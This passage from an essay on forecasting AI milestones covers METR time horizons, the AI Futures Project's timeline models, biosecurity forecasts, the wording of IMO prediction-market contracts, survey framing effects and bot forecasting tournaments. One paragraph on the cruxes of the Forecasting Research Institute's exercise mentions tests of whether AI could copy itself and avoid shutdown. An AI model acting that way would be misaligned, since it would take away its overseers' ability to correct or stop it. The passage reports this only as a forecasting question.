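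Human hours also become less meaningful as tasks get longer. METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. Cotra argues that many software projects that take months are partly like this, since teams can divide them into pieces. If so, an AI that reliably finishes 80-hour tasks might handle much larger projects by splitting them up for other AIs, and its measured horizon could rise suddenly.

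She doubts that this will fully work, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. One of her colleagues at METR suggested measuring difficulty by how long a task takes a large team instead of one person, which would remove some of the problem.

### What can current systems already do?

Forecasters can also start from what AI can do today, but they often don't know what that is. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated when AI would reach various abilities. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems with laboratory experiments on viruses.

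According to the study's summary, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected AI to match the top team after 2030. The institute then tested this with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 already did so in April 2025. The institute thinks AI had probably reached another of the abilities too, strong performance on long written questions about biological risks. Some of these results came within months of the survey, and the median forecast for matching the top team was more than five years too late.

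Of the 46 experts, 78% had a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. They knew how hard the problems were for virologists, which most of the generalists did not. Both groups still expected a wait until around 2030, and neither had a measurement of how well the models performed.

The respondents in the biosecurity study couldn't have looked up whether models had already surpassed experts. SecureBio says it hadn't expected to find that they had begun to do so a year earlier. In the XPT, by contrast, superforecasters apparently missed a MATH score that Google had already announced. The biosecurity respondents could still have given a chatbot a few laboratory problems to see how it did.

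Not knowing what AI can already do also distorts forecasts about other things. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists. Because AI had already matched them, the experts' answers implied a risk closer to 1.5%. But some experts might have lowered the 1.5% estimate if they had known that AI had reached that level so soon.

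Information that is only a few months old can cause large errors when AI improves this fast. METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. A forecaster who still believed this was the record in January 2026 and assumed a four-month doubling time would have predicted 18 hours by the end of the year, instead of the 39 hours implied by the actual record. METR takes at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, so even people who follow its page carefully have slightly outdated information.

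Forecasters sometimes expect too much, as those in the AI Digest survey did after OpenAI announced o3's score on FrontierMath. But they probably underestimate current systems more often than they overestimate them, because they notice a single impressive score but not an ability that nobody has tested.

### Information from inside the companies

People at AI companies see models before the public does, but they also have reasons to be optimistic. The AI Futures Project tries to allow for both. In its April 2026 update, the project noted that some company researchers it respects expected AI research to be automated sooner than the project did. It gave their view only a little weight because many other researchers expect automation later. But if nobody at the companies thought they could automate their software engineering by 2029, the project would consider that a good reason to doubt they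 could.

Staff surveys are hard to use for the same reason. Lifland and colleagues cite surveys in which Anthropic employees estimated how much AI sped up their work. The typical answer rose from 1.25 times in September 2025 to 4 times in the spring of 2026. METR's second trial with programmers, by contrast, found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thinks this is too low.

The employees probably exaggerate. Lifland and colleagues argue that the survey answers can still show how fast the speed-up is growing, as long as the exaggeration isn't growing too. That is reasonable in principle, but part of the increase could come from differences between the two surveys. The first covered 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code and reported a median, while the second reported a geometric mean.

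Information from inside a company did move the group's forecast a lot in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to an estimate by METR that they had not expected: Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had given a 50% chance that by 2029 a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without automated ones. Now all of them thought a company would probably reach that point in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

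METR was uncertain about its estimate and would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. But outsiders had no other way to learn about the speed-up, just as they had no way to know in October that someone was close to proving the Riemann hypothesis. Without such information, outsiders tend to expect too little progress, while company leaders' public predictions, such as Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code, have tended to overestimate it.

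### Building a model of AI progress

The AI Futures Project also uses a structural model, which represents the causes of progress with equations instead of extending a single trend. The model starts with METR's time horizon and a guess at how long that horizon must be before AI can do all of a company's coding. It then adds the growth of computing power and research staff, and how much AI speeds up its own development. The group runs the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities to produce a range of dates.

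A model like this can combine effects that a simple trend leaves out, but its results depend heavily on how its makers build it. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind *AI 2027*. With median values for every quantity, the old model put a "superhuman coder", an AI far more productive than a company's best programmers, in January 2027, and the new one in December 2031. The group broke down this difference of about five years.

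| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up its own development less before it reaches the milestone | about 2 years later |
| New values for other quantities, mostly about the time horizon | about 1 year later |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year later |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | about 1 year later |

The group attributes only 0.6 years of the five to METR's 80% time horizon growing more slowly than the old model had implied. Most of the rest came from reconsidering how AI research works, and some from correcting mistakes. The group hadn't noticed that the old model assumed software improvements would never get harder to find. A bug also exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived.

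Lifland's forecast changed less than the model's. When the old model gave a median of December 2028, his was 2030 because he suspected the model contained undiscovered mistakes. He thinks this adjustment has held up well.

The forecasts moved back toward earlier dates in April 2026. Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, went from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. New measurements played a larger part this time. Both men had estimated the current doubling time at 5.5 months, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

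Small changes like these have large effects because many doublings lie between today's models and the milestone. The best 80% horizon that spring was about 1.5 hours, and Kokotajlo had assumed that an automated coder would need a horizon of three years, or about 6,000 working hours. The gap is 12 doublings, so shortening each doubling by a month and a half makes the forecast date 18 months earlier.

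He also lowered the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, though no measurement determined the size of the change. This removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. The two changes add up to two years in this simplified calculation. His forecast moved less than that because later doublings take less time in the full model.

When a reader asked why the two men disagreed, the AI Futures Project pointed first to their different doubling times. But a half-month difference in doubling time adds up to only six months over 12 doublings, and their medians were two years apart. The rest of the gap must come from other assumptions and from Lifland's allowance for errors in the model.

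By August, the group was dissatisfied with using the time horizon alone, partly because nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder would need. It added two methods, one based on company revenue and one on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2 times, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20 times. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the method predicts an automated coder in May 2028.

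The date depends heavily on the first number. Starting from 1.2 times, the top of METR's range, gives May 2029, and starting from 4 times, the figure in Anthropic's staff survey, gives September 2027. The model is simple enough that two forecasters can see exactly which number they disagree about, which is hard to do with intuitions, but they can't use it to determine who is right.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made the group somewhat more confident, but the agreement may come partly from how the group made its choices. The group says it tried not to look at the results while choosing its numbers, but might have leaned unconsciously towards its existing views, and Lifland had seen the simplified model's results before setting his uplift numbers.

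Some structural models depend less on their makers' revisions. The AI Futures Project describes an earlier one, the Full Takeoff Model, which put human-level AI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than its creator had expected, and updating the model with the new data moves its forecast about a decade earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Typical errors

| Evidence | Typical error | Direction |
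|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | Using the long-run growth rate after growth has sped up | Too slow |
| Trend extrapolation of a score | Extending a straight line instead of a logistic curve | Too slow at low scores, too fast near the ceiling |
| Base rates and no change | Counting years in which AI could not yet compete | Too slow for AI results, often about right for public opinion |
| Difficulty for people | Treating human hours as a measure of difficulty for AI | Too slow where AI can check its work, too fast where it needs judgement |
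| Current systems | Relying on old or missing measurements | Usually too slow, sometimes too fast after a striking score |
| Inside knowledge | Trusting people with a stake in the result, or not having the information at all | Company leaders too fast, outsiders too slow |
| Structural models | Overlooking an assumption or a bug | Either, and too fast in *AI 2027* |

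## How much of the disagreement comes from the wording of questions?

Two forecasters with the same evidence can give different forecasts because they are answering different questions. Differences in wording explain little of the gap between groups in the XPT or LEAP, where everyone read the same question wording. They matter most when people compare forecasts from different sources, as they did with the Olympiad gold medal.

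### A gold medal that didn't count

By late July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google had both earned gold-level scores at the Olympiad. Yet in the last trades that Struct lists for Polymarket's contract on whether any AI would win a gold medal there by the end of the year, "Yes" cost a tenth of a cent and "No" cost 99.9 cents. Struct doesn't list the final payout, but at those prices traders considered "No" almost certain.

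The reason is that the contract's rules named two sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, and "Yes" paid out if either showed that an AI had won. Kalshi's contract worked the same way, though a casual reader could easily miss it. The headline on Kalshi's market page was "AI wins IMO gold medal this year?", and the summary below it also described an AI winning the gold medal. The full terms, in Kalshi's *IMOAI*, are narrower and pay only if somebody has won the Grand Challenge or the AIMO Grand Prize.

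A gold-level score alone does not win either the IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize. The Grand Challenge proposed that the AI receive the problems in Lean and answer with proofs that a computer can check within ten minutes, and that its makers release it as open-source software before the first day of the contest. The two models of July 2025 wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and their makers kept the models private. The AIMO Prize, which the trading firm XTX Markets funds, accepts ordinary language. But according to its *About the Prize*, the $5 million goes to a model that reaches gold standard in a competition the organisers have approved, and the winners must share their work publicly.

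One of the two contests, the Grand Challenge, had in practice stopped running. In November 2024, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard called it "basically an inactive idea from many years ago" in the forum thread *2nd AIMO Progress Prize* (Rute, 2024). Daniel Selsam, who had started it, had lost interest after deciding that AI would do better with ordinary language than with formal proofs. He turned out to be right, and this made the challenge harder to win.

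In the thread *gdm claims gold medal* (Thaman, 2025), people in the challenge's forum agreed almost at once that Google's result did not qualify. One participant suggested that the committee could relax its rules, since the Olympiad's graders had already checked the proofs. Buzzard replied that the intent had "absolutely" been to demand formal proofs and open-source methods.

That left the AIMO Prize. In January 2025, the best entry in its second preliminary contest had solved 27 of 50 problems, which were about as hard as those in a national Olympiad but needed only a numerical answer. Open models were therefore a long way from writing gold-level proofs, whatever private models could do.

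### What the price measured

An AI had to be good enough for gold before anyone could award it either prize, so the price combined two forecasts:

chance of "Yes" = chance that an AI reaches gold standard × chance that it then wins a prize under the rules

A price of 30 cents could come from a trader who gave AI a 30% chance of gold and was sure the prize would follow. It could also come from one who gave AI a 90% chance of gold and thought the prize had a one-in-three chance of following. The price is therefore only a lower limit on the trader's probability of an AI gold.

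Manifold's market, which required only a gold-level score, stood at 70% in the spring of 2025, while Kalshi's, which also required a prize, stood at 30%. These prices would have implied the same view of AI if traders thought a gold-level score had a 43% chance of being followed by a prize. Someone who knew the state of the Grand Challenge would have put that chance much lower, so some of Kalshi's buyers probably either had not read the terms or expected the exchange to interpret them generously. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains that a Kalshi staff member decides unclear cases, and that with thousands of markets resolving each month, some are bound to be unclear.

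The choice of question also changes who looks like the better forecaster. A 30% forecast gets a good Brier score of 0.09 if the question is whether an AI won a prize and none did. The same forecast gets 0.49, much worse than answering 50%, if the question is whether an AI reached gold standard and one did.

Manifold had a third version, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025). Its access rule required only that some people outside the lab had been able to run the model, but the question still resolved "No" on 29 July, ten days after OpenAI's announcement.

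| Question | What "Yes" required | After the 2025 contest |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, on the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet | Gold-level score by any AI built before the contest | 93% after OpenAI's announcement |
| Manifold, on publicly accessible AI | Gold-level score by an AI that some outsiders could run | Resolved "No" |
| Polymarket, 2025 | An AI wins the Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize | 0.1% in the last trades |

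Polymarket used the same two sources again for 2026. In June, Struct showed "Yes" at 82 cents, in a market where 99 traders had exchanged only about $6,000. In July, a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI to earn a perfect score on the Olympiad's problems, as Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. The price then fell sharply, and an unofficial copy of Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* from August gives 15% in one place and 22% in another.

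A perfect score can't have made either prize less likely. The buyers at 82 cents had probably bet on the headline before others pointed out the rules. Anyone who read the price as a forecast of AI's mathematical ability would have concluded that AI had become much worse at math that summer. The copy isn't an official record, so the exact August price is uncertain, but a fall of about 60 points is too large to be a copying error.

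Another Polymarket contract was worded in a way that did not reflect what AI had already achieved. Struct's *nothing ever happens ai edition* records a bet that none of five AI events would occur between 19 September and 31 December 2025. One of the five was an AI winning Olympiad gold. AI had already reached that standard, but there was no Olympiad in those months. Traders paid 99.9 cents for the bet.

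### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

Wording also shifts the answers of people who have no money at stake. In the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, Katja Grace and her colleagues randomly gave people different versions of a question about high-level machine intelligence. One group estimated how many years it would take for the chance of it existing to reach 50%, and their median answer was 40 years. Another group estimated the probability that it would exist in 40 years, and their median answer was 30%. If the wording made no difference, the second median would have been about 50%.

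People expect AI later when asked how likely it is to arrive by a fixed date, and this was also true for most of the narrower tasks in the survey. If the event happened, someone who said 50% would score about three-quarters of a bit better than someone who said 30%. That is nearly as large as the one-bit difference between Christiano and Yudkowsky, whose disagreement was real.

This problem often affects comparisons between forecasting sites. Many Metaculus questions ask for a date, while a market contract has a fixed deadline. A Metaculus median of 2030 and a 35% price for "before 2031" could come from people with the same beliefs. But the researchers were forecasting decades ahead, and nobody has shown that the effect is as large for a benchmark score due in December.

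Changing what the AI has to do made an even bigger difference. The survey also asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. In the 2023 round, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for the full automation of occupations until 2116, 69 years later.

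An occupation seems to consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. If so, the second date can't be later than the first. Some people dispute that the two are equivalent, but that probably doesn't explain a 69-year gap. Before giving a date, the people who got the occupations version considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made them think of obstacles that "every task" doesn't bring to mind. It's unclear which answer is closer to what the researchers believe, and they may not have had a settled belief before they were asked.

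The format of the answer matters too, especially for small probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) cites an experiment that the institute published in 2023 on the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 5% among people who answered with a percentage, and 1 in 15 million among people who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. An author of the LEAP report replied that the gap comes from the difficulty of eliciting very low probabilities and isn't typical of wording effects. That is probably right, but many forecasts of AI milestones have been low probabilities, including the XPT's 2.3% for Olympiad gold.

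### Predicting a vote

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios for the end of 2030. The institute initially reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. But the survey had asked panellists to predict what percentage of LEAP's members would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was.

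Bouchard, who noticed the problem, compares it to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that she has a 55% chance of winning.

The blogger titotal worked out how far apart the numbers can be. In an example adapted from that analysis, a panellist believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose it anyway. Her average expectation for the vote is

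0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

LEAP scored this question by squared error, so her best answer is 36%. If it had used absolute error, her best answer would have been 20%, the result she considers more likely. The same belief can therefore lead to an answer of 23%, 36% or 20%, depending on the question and the scoring rule.

If an expert predicts a vote share of *r*, and expects a share of *a* after rapid progress and *b* otherwise, her probability of rapid progress is (*r* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*). An expert who predicted 23% with the expectations above believed there was only about a 4% chance of rapid progress. One who also predicted 23%, but expected 60% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happened and 10% if it didn't, believed there was a 26% chance. The survey didn't collect *a* or *b*, so nobody can calculate the experts' probabilities from the published figure.

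All this assumes that panellists answered the question as written, and some did not. One superforecaster admitted misreading it. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what to predict. Since the institute's own staff described the answers as probabilities, other respondents probably thought of them that way too. The 23% then mixes two kinds of answers in unknown proportions.

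The institute corrected its report and its public announcement. Both now give 23% as the average expert's forecast of the share of panellists who will choose "rapid". Its researchers defended the question itself because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas a vote gives a definite result that the institute can use to score forecasts and reward accuracy. They also pointed out that each of the report's five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepts both points and suggests asking for the plain probability first, then adding a question about the vote for scoring. That seems the best solution, because the first answer shows what people believe and the second can be checked.

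Bouchard originally complained that even the "slow" progress scenario includes AI that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard thinks AI has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting that far by the end of 2030, and suspects that calling the scenario "slow" pushed everyone's answers up. The LEAP author answered that panellists only had to choose the best match, so a world with less progress would still count as slow. He added that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

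The software part no longer looks extreme, given METR's estimate of a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, though METR's tasks differ from freelance jobs. The household robot part still looks extreme. The scenario combined abilities that improve at very different speeds, so two panellists could agree about each of them and still choose different scenarios. The panellists also disagreed about what AI could already do in 2025, which accounts for some of the spread in their answers.

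### The same test, different scores

Benchmark questions have these problems too, even though their answers are numbers, because a score depends on which version of the test counts, who runs it and how. All three issues arose in the AI Digest's questions about 2025.

OSWorld's maintainers revised many of its tasks in mid-2025, so scores from the start and end of that year don't measure quite the same thing. Epoch AI first reported the final score as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%. That doubled the error of the median forecast of 60%, from 6.3 points to 12.6, months after the forecasters had answered.

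OpenAI announced that o3 scored 24% on FrontierMath, but Epoch AI measured 18.7%. People who answered the survey after the announcement expected a rise of about 27 points from OpenAI's figure, to 51%. The same rise from Epoch AI's figure would have given a forecast of about 46% and halved their error. Both scores could be right, because a score depends on how much computing power the model gets for each problem and which version the testers use. But when a forecast based on a company's score is judged against an independent one, the gap between the two scores introduces an error that the forecaster can't see.

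The RE-Bench result of 1.13 came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the benchmark's seven tasks. The tasks' maximum scores range from 1.25 to 2.53, so the highest possible average on five tasks could be from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two were missing. The median forecast was therefore nearly exact partly by luck. Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might also have scored higher if anyone had tested them.

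The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high, and the median respondent gave this a 40% chance. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks it rates, so the organisers could not resolve the question or score the forecasts, even though models may well have become more persuasive that year. The three risk questions that did resolve had a milder version of this problem, because a rating goes up only if a model becomes more capable and the company says so. Some respondents lowered their forecasts because they thought OpenAI had a reason not to say so.

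### Rewriting the Olympiad question

Polymarket's 2025 question was whether any AI would get a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 31 December. Read literally, it is hopeless, because the Olympiad gives medals only to students. Someone who wanted to forecast AI's ability could have written this instead:

> Will an AI score enough points for a gold medal on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad? Its developers must finish building it before the contest starts. The AI has 4.5 hours for each day's three problems, has no internet access, and submits one solution per problem. It may work in ordinary language or in Lean. People may translate the problems into Lean but may not help in any other way. The AI need not be public or open-source. Either the Olympiad's coordinators or three former medallists who do not work for the developer must mark the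 solutions. The question resolves "Yes" if such a result is public by 31 August 2025, and "No" otherwise.

This version of the question would have resolved on the day Google announced its result. The rules don't depend on a committee that might have stopped meeting, and they include a second group of graders in case the coordinators decline. They also cover the case where nobody reports a result. If a lab reached gold level but didn't announce it until September, the question would still wrongly resolve "No", but a later deadline would make everyone wait longer for an answer that usually arrives within days.

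Forecasters who care about open-source models or the prizes need separate questions. The Polymarket price was so hard to interpret because one question combined every condition.

The drawback of the longer version is that many people read only the headline, as the traders who paid 82 cents in June 2026 probably did. Polymarket could have avoided much of the confusion by keeping its rules and changing the title to "Will an AI win the IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO Grand Prize?" Few readers would have taken a low price for that question as a forecast that AI couldn't solve Olympiad problems.

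## What narrows the disagreement?

Careful wording removes disagreement that arises because forecasters interpret a question differently. Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the remaining disagreement, including paid debates and forecasts by AI systems. Much of their evidence comes from other subjects or from questions about the distant future, so it applies only indirectly to short-term AI milestones.

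Bringing forecasters closer together doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold medal and experts gave 8.6%, for an average log score of −4.5 bits. Settling on the midpoint, about 5.5%, would have scored hardly better, at −4.2 bits. Forecasts of 20% and 50% would have been much further apart in percentage points but would have averaged −1.7 bits.

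### Paid debate

The XPT's organisers paid for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, but four months of debate changed few minds. The superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts during the tournament, but probably more to catch up with Google's result than because an argument had persuaded them.

Neither group had a strong reason to defer to the other, because nobody had a scored record on questions like these. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later reported that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, which wouldn't have given either group a strong reason to defer.

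Discussion can improve forecasts even if rival camps still disagree. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites randomised trials from the Good Judgment Project, an earlier forecasting research programme, in which teams consistently did better than individuals. Good Judgment sells forecasts made by teams, so it has a stake in this result, and the trials weren't about AI milestones.

### Eight weeks between two camps

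In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more intensive exercise with 22 people. Its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, is about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, and contains little that is directly about next year's benchmark scores. But the exercise is the most thorough attempt to make two camps of AI forecasters converge, and the participants spent much of their time looking for short-term questions that would bring them closer together.

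The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The participants read background material, wrote to each other and met on video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

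From start to end, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimate.

The debate probably caused only part of that. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. The institute had also picked people for their strong views, and people picked for extreme answers tend to give slightly less extreme ones when asked again, whatever happens in between.

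Members of each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they kept disagreeing. The institute traced much of the disagreement to starting assumptions. Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often been fatal for less intelligent ones. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

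The two groups largely agreed that very capable AI would arrive at some point. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They also gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. They disagreed about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

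### What a crux has to do

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts of catastrophe. Most of the questions they worked on will resolve by 2030.

One of the best questions asked whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics said a real demonstration would move them more than theory had. Concerned participants said they would worry less if years of progress went by without one. The institute calculated that learning the answer should shrink the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%.

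That seems very little for eight weeks' work, but simple arithmetic shows why it is hard to do better. A person's forecast is an average of the forecast she would make if some event happened, *y*, and the one she would make if it didn't, *n*, weighted by the probability *c* that she gives the event:

forecast = *c* × *y* + (1 − *c*) × *n*

The institute illustrates this with a concerned participant who starts at 25%. She gives some event a 20% chance, and would drop to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't, so her expected forecast is still 25%. By her own estimate, there is an 80% chance that she will move by less than five points, and away from the sceptics. For at least half of the participants in each group, the best question was about this informative or more so.

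If two people agree about what an event would mean, so they share *y* and *n*, and disagree only about how likely it is, the gap between their forecasts is (*c*₁ − *c*₂) × (*y* − *n*). If one gives the event a 90% chance and the other 10%, it can explain a 25-point gap only if each person's forecast would differ by about 31 points depending on whether the event happened. A short-term question can therefore close a large gap only if the two people already disagree sharply about that question. Such questions can be rare. The best one Christiano and Yudkowsky found was the Olympiad bet, where their forecasts were 8% and 16%.

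The two camps also had different cruxes. The concerned group's strongest cruxes were mostly about AI safety research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. An answer that changed one group's forecasts would often have left the other's unchanged. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities were weak cruxes for both groups, so even if one side is right about the next few milestones, most of the disagreement about 2100 will probably remain.

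A surprisingly good crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks people mostly treat such a change as a sign of important new information, though some may just follow their friends. If everyone waits for respected peers to move first, evidence could take longer than it should to change anyone's mind.

### Asking what a result would change

In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, in which eight people experienced in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. They then said how that chance would change if AI achieved various results by 2027.

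The survey defined the speed-up in terms of effective compute, which is how much more computing power developers would have needed to match a newer model with older methods. It therefore includes better algorithms as well as bigger budgets. The threefold speed-up happens if effective compute grows as much within some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

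| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a threefold speed-up | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers on month-long, open-ended research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

If AI completed the month-long projects, the gap would shrink from 12 points to 2.5, because the superforecasters would move most of the way to the experts' estimate.

Neither group would change its forecasts much if AI beat people on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, a benchmark the AI Digest's survey also used, mainly because many participants already expected this. Someone who is 90% sure of a result can raise an 8% forecast to at most 8.9% (8 / 0.9) when it happens. One participant also thought RE-Bench tested too little of the originality and open-ended planning that research needs.

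Sarma and colleagues describe a similar problem in the dispute over whether today's methods can lead to AGI with just more computing power. Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so another record won't settle the dispute. The review suggests watching whether the largest models can handle new kinds of problems, especially long ones with many steps.

METR concludes that seeing whether AI can do the month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about the speed-up. That seems true only if AI succeeds. The superforecasters' 8% has to be an average of the two cases, so if AI fails, their forecast must fall below 8%. The experts' forecast would hardly change unless they consider success almost certain. For example, superforecasters who gave success a 30% chance would drop to about 4% after a failure, while experts who gave it 50% would still be at 19.5%. The gap would then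 be wider than it is now. (Medians don't have to follow this arithmetic exactly, but each person's own answers do.)

These are also predictions of how people would change their minds, and people may react differently when a result arrives, for instance by deciding the test was easier than they had thought. With 18 participants, one or two unusual answers can shift a median. METR also saw signs that some participants had understood the speed-up differently.

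METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. That makes the superforecasters' 8% forecast look low, although the survey uses a different measure and requires the speed-up to last two years.

### Does the same news move people together?

Researchers could test directly whether a new result narrows the disagreement by showing it to a random half of a group of experts and superforecasters, then comparing how the two halves' forecasts change. Nobody seems to have done this for AI milestones.

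Some indirect evidence suggests that news moves forecasts a lot. For example, the AI Digest's FrontierMath forecasts jumped after o3, although different people answered before and after. When LEAP repeated its question about 2040, superforecasters moved closer to the experts, but the public fell further behind the experts, probably because the public followed the news less closely.

Two people who read the same news and agree completely about what it means can still move further apart in percentage points. Suppose one gives a milestone a 2% chance and the other 20%. Both then see a result they consider four times as likely if the milestone is on its way as if it isn't, so both multiply their odds by four. The first moves to 7.5% and the second to 50%, and the gap grows from 18 points to more than 42. It takes five such results to bring them to 95.4% and 99.6%.

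METR surveyed experts and superforecasters about four extreme events, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving in one year. The median expert gave each more than an 18% chance, and the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. Both groups raised their forecasts by similar factors when they assumed that AI progress became three or even ten times as fast. They remained far apart because doubling a forecast, for example, would add more than 18 percentage points to the experts' figure and less than half a point to the superforecasters'.

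The gap between two sides' forecasts can widen after a piece of news even if both interpret it the same way. Comparing each side's odds before and after the news would show whether they did, but most reports of disagreement give only percentages.

### Short questions, asked often

Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. The organisers would record the accuracy of machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets, and use the results to decide how much weight to give each on longer-term questions. They would also standardise question wording so that forecasts from different sites could be compared.

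The precedent for scoring forecasts is the geopolitical tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Scoring identified people and methods that did much better than the baselines, but it isn't clear that it made the participants agree more. Scores mostly help people who use forecasts decide whom to believe.

A short deadline would have helped to settle when AI agents could carry out week-long projects. The review says this could happen by the late 2020s if METR's long-run trend held, and as early as late 2026 or early 2027 if the recent faster growth continued. A report in November 2026 said that the latest models could finish tasks that take a person about a week. Anyone who had forecast a date for this in April would have learned within eight months which trend was the better guide.

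Building a track record that shows which forecasters are better would still take a while. Even after 20 questions, the worse of two forecasters can be ahead. At LEAP's pace of five or six questions a month, asking 20 would take about four months, and with deadlines 6 to 24 months away, the last answer would arrive 10 to 28 months after the start. Correlated results would lengthen the wait, and by then the forecasters would be judging a different generation of AI.

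The organisers would also have to classify forecasters carefully. The review cites Jacob Steinhardt's benchmark contests as evidence that superforecasters did worst, but it mistakenly counts Hypermind's paid crowd as superforecasters, which makes superforecasters look worse than they were. Steinhardt ranked the crowd separately, below the XPT's superforecasters.

### Weighting by track record

Pooling forecasts produces one number, but the forecasters still disagree. Pooling can improve accuracy, as it did in the XPT, but it leaves open whether to weight all forecasters equally.

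The clearest recent test used AI systems instead of people. Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI forecasting programs, or "bots", answer questions about the coming months on subjects from elections to company results. In the spring 2026 tournament, it ranked 173 bots on questions that its human professionals did not answer, then combined the best bots into a team and scored the team on 99 questions that the professionals did answer. Because Metaculus picked the team and scored it on different questions, hindsight can't explain the result.

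The best single bot scored 4.5 points per question below the professionals. Teams of two to ten bots scored about 2 points below them. Larger teams did worse, and adding bots beyond the top 50 made little further difference. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the summer tournament, the top ten scored 0.26 points below the professionals and a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below.

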